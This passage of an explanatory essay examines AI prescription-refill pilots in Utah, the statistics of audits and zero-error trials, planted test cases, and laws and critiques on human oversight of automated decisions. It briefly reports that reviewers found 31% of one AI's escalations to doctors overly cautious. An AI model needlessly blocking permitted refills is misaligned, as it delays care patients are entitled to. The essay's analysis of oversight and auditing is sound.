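Another reason both figures may overstate the AI's performance is that the doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. A stricter test would have doctors question some of the patients themselves and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

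The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Reviewers thought 31% of the clinical escalations were overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might spare many patients a needless wait, but earlier results would no longer fully apply to the changed program. Doctronic could first run the new version on the old cases without acting on its decisions, paying most attention to the cases it newly approves.

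#### What a short trial may miss

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the refill pilot immediately. It objected that it had not been consulted, and warned that people who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement was a controlled test and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

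A doctor's review of each refill doesn't fully address the board's concern, because a renewal can be safe today even when a better drug exists. The harm from staying on a worse drug would also be hard to detect in a one-year pilot, and harder still in Nolla's first two stages, which last at least four and eight weeks. However, Doctronic points out that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Its agreement limits how many refills someone can have before seeing a clinician, which might make its process stricter than some doctors' usual practice.

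The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. The state's AI office told KSL that board members had helped develop Nolla's pilot.

### What a run without errors can show

Suppose Nolla's first 100 patients include no serious errors. If every patient independently has a probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

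(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n patients without an error. That limit is about 3% after 100 patients, 0.6% after 500, and 0.24% after the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases. If one error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

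Suppose a program makes an error that kills one patient in 10,000. The chance of at least one such death is about 1% among the first 100 patients and 5% among the first 500, so the program would usually pass both stages without a death. If it were then used for 200,000 patients a year, the error would kill about 20 of them. A trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one death.

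A refill mistake with an acne cream is unlikely to kill anyone, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding when combined with some other drugs. Doctors may make fatal refill mistakes as often as Doctronic does, but the trial was too small to measure either rate.

The rule also holds only if later patients resemble the earlier ones and reviewers recognise every error. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, a clean record over 500 patients is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 0.9%, rather than 0.6%. A clean overall record is weak evidence about any one drug, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs come to fewer than two per drug, and the drugs range from vitamin supplements to treatments for an irregular heartbeat.

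Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that Doctronic would have doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The formulary has nine classes, so doctors would review 2,250 prescriptions instead of those for 250 patients, which would be much more informative. In Fierce Healthcare's account of the second phase, however, doctors would check only 10% of cases instead of all of them. For 1,000 patients, that would be 100 checks, and finding no errors would leave an error rate of 3% possible, compared with 0.3% if doctors checked every case.

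#### Testing the rare case directly

A company can test the program on invented dangerous cases instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes a combination of drugs that makes a renewal deadly, and the program misses it 10% of the time. One patient in 10,000 would then die. Testers could invent 300 patients who all take the combination. If the program refuses every renewal, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1%, and deaths from this cause below about one in 100,000 patients.

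Three hundred invented patients can therefore show more about this danger than 30,000 ordinary ones. But invented patients test only the dangers somebody has thought of, and real patients may describe their medicines less clearly than invented ones do. Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tried its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. How reassuring that is depends on who decided the right answers and how many of the cases were difficult.

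### How large an audit sample should be

Once doctors stop reading every case, an audit sample has to reveal problems they would have seen. The chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the organisation needs about 3/p cases:

| True error rate | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

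The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. If Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains 100 of them. Within three months, reviewers will probably find an error that affects 1% of prescriptions. Finding one that affects 0.1% could take two and a half years, but the pilot lasts only one year.

An organisation can get more from its reviews by sampling risky cases more heavily. If 40 of 1,000 monthly refills are for blood thinners, a 10% sample will include about four of them. Reading all 40 takes 36 more reviews. When the organisation calculates its overall error rate, it must give each blood thinner case less weight, or the program will look worse than it is.

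Nolla's plan to review every escalation and side effect is sensible, but those reviews miss patients whose cases the program doesn't escalate and who don't notice a side effect. Only the random sample covers those patients.

### Planting test cases

An organisation that relies on human auditors to measure the program's mistakes should know how many the auditors miss. Airports use threat image projection to measure what their baggage screeners miss. The X-ray machine occasionally adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the picture of a real bag. When the screener responds, or fails to, the machine reveals that the threat was fake and records the result.

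Planting threats also makes them less rare, which affects how well people search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, planted mammograms in a hospital's normal workload over several months, so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer.

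A test with many planted cases will therefore overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day. To measure the usual catch rate, an organisation has to plant cases so rarely that they hardly change what reviewers expect. An organisation that wants to keep reviewers alert can instead plant many cases. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more rare targets afterwards.

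Planted images test only part of the job. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover investigators had carried banned items through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also involved searches of people, which planted images don't cover. Similarly, a finance department that plants fake invoices would learn whether clerks notice them, but not whether a clerk would refuse a director who wanted one paid. And if screeners see the same fake gun often enough, they may learn to recognise that image rather than guns in general.

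### Deciding in advance when people take over again

Staff who have spent a year automating a step will be tempted to explain away a bad month. An organisation can reduce that temptation by deciding beforehand which results will bring human review back.

Suppose an organisation audits 100 decisions a month, expects an error rate of 2%, and will restore full review if it finds five or more errors in a month. If the true rate stays at 2%, it will find that many by chance in about 5% of months. If the rate rises to 6%, it has a 72% chance of restoring full review in the first month and a 92% chance of doing so within two. With a limit of four errors, it would tend to respond sooner but have more false alarms.

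Human review should return immediately after some events, such as a single serious injury or a sharp change in the kind of requests coming in, whatever the error count. A new version of the program should go back at least one stage, because the evidence that justified removing the reviewers came from the old version.

Under Doctronic's agreement, an individual case can go back to a doctor in three ways. The AI refers the case if it finds conflicting information or a possible complication, the patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can ask for one after receiving the prescription. The pharmacist is a particularly useful check because the label shows that an AI issued the renewal, and the pharmacist may have information about the patient that the AI lacks.

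Either the state or Doctronic can also end the whole pilot at any time and for any reason. This gives them a legal way back to human review, but using it requires enough doctors to do the reviews. Suppose a company renews 50,000 prescriptions a month and each review takes five minutes. Checking a 10% sample takes about 417 hours a month, or three full-time doctors. Checking every case takes about 4,167 hours, or about 30 doctors. A company that has kept only three doctors can't return to full review, even if it planned to.

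Doctronic could take fewer requests until it hires more doctors, but the patients it turned away would have to go elsewhere, and its proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. For someone on blood pressure tablets, a sudden halt to renewals might be more dangerous than the fault that caused it. One solution is to restore human review only for the affected drugs and give other patients a short renewal while doctors investigate.

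The remaining doctors also need to keep up their skills, for instance by handling some patients without the AI. The company would then learn how long a full review takes, before it has to rely on one.

### What the law requires

Some organisations are not free to remove the person at all. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

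High-risk uses include hiring, individual credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not most supplier payments or software releases. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

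Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. An employer could give a trained recruiter clear instructions and a stop button without knowing whether the recruiter would notice a bad decision. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. They could still make the same mistake if they both rely on the same blurred photograph.

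Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

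Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation cannot escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token signature. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

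The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the changes took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". For many decisions, the UK has therefore replaced a required check beforehand with a right to appeal, which protects only the people who use it.

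According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026), California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The law requires a manager to support any AI-driven dismissal or disciplinary action with other evidence, such as performance reviews, so merely signing off on the program's conclusion is not enough. The requirement won't help much if the performance review came from the same data, or if the manager looks only for evidence that supports the program's conclusion.

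California and Utah are also moving in opposite directions on AI in medicine. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Utah's agreements leave the company responsible for what its AI does. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI's output. Doctronic's agreement protects a doctor from professional discipline just for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. This is fairer than blaming a doctor who never saw the case, but it also removes one reason for the doctor to review it.

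### Can a duty of human oversight do harm?

Ben Green argues that many such laws make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to judge when to override an algorithm. According to the research, people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right.

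His second objection is that a rule requiring a human reviewer can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable even when the review doesn't work, so an agency may adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise have defended. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer. On this view, an ineffective reviewer is worse than none, because without one the agency would have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to act alone.

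Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision before doing so, and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply to Green is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list other roles, including slowing a process down and respecting the dignity of the people it affects, and a reviewer may do both without catching many errors. Green's argument still applies to a law that promises accuracy when its reviewers provide only courtesy. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend.

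Others accept that oversight often fails but think organisations can improve it. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, suitable intentions and control over their own behaviour. Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, had the power to refuse but perhaps not enough knowledge or attention. Green could answer that this supports his position, since nobody should rely on overseers until a test has shown that they meet these conditions.

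His remedy could also become a formality, because an agency that wants an algorithm can choose an easy test or have its own staff mark the results. A silent run would be harder to manipulate if an outside body investigated the disagreements, and so would a planted test if the agency didn't know which cases were fake.

Requiring proof first also favours the agency's current practice, which may never have been similarly tested. Michigan, for instance, later reversed 44% of its investigators' fraud findings. In a Utah county with no doctor, a patient whose prescription has run out may be choosing between an unproven AI and no refill.
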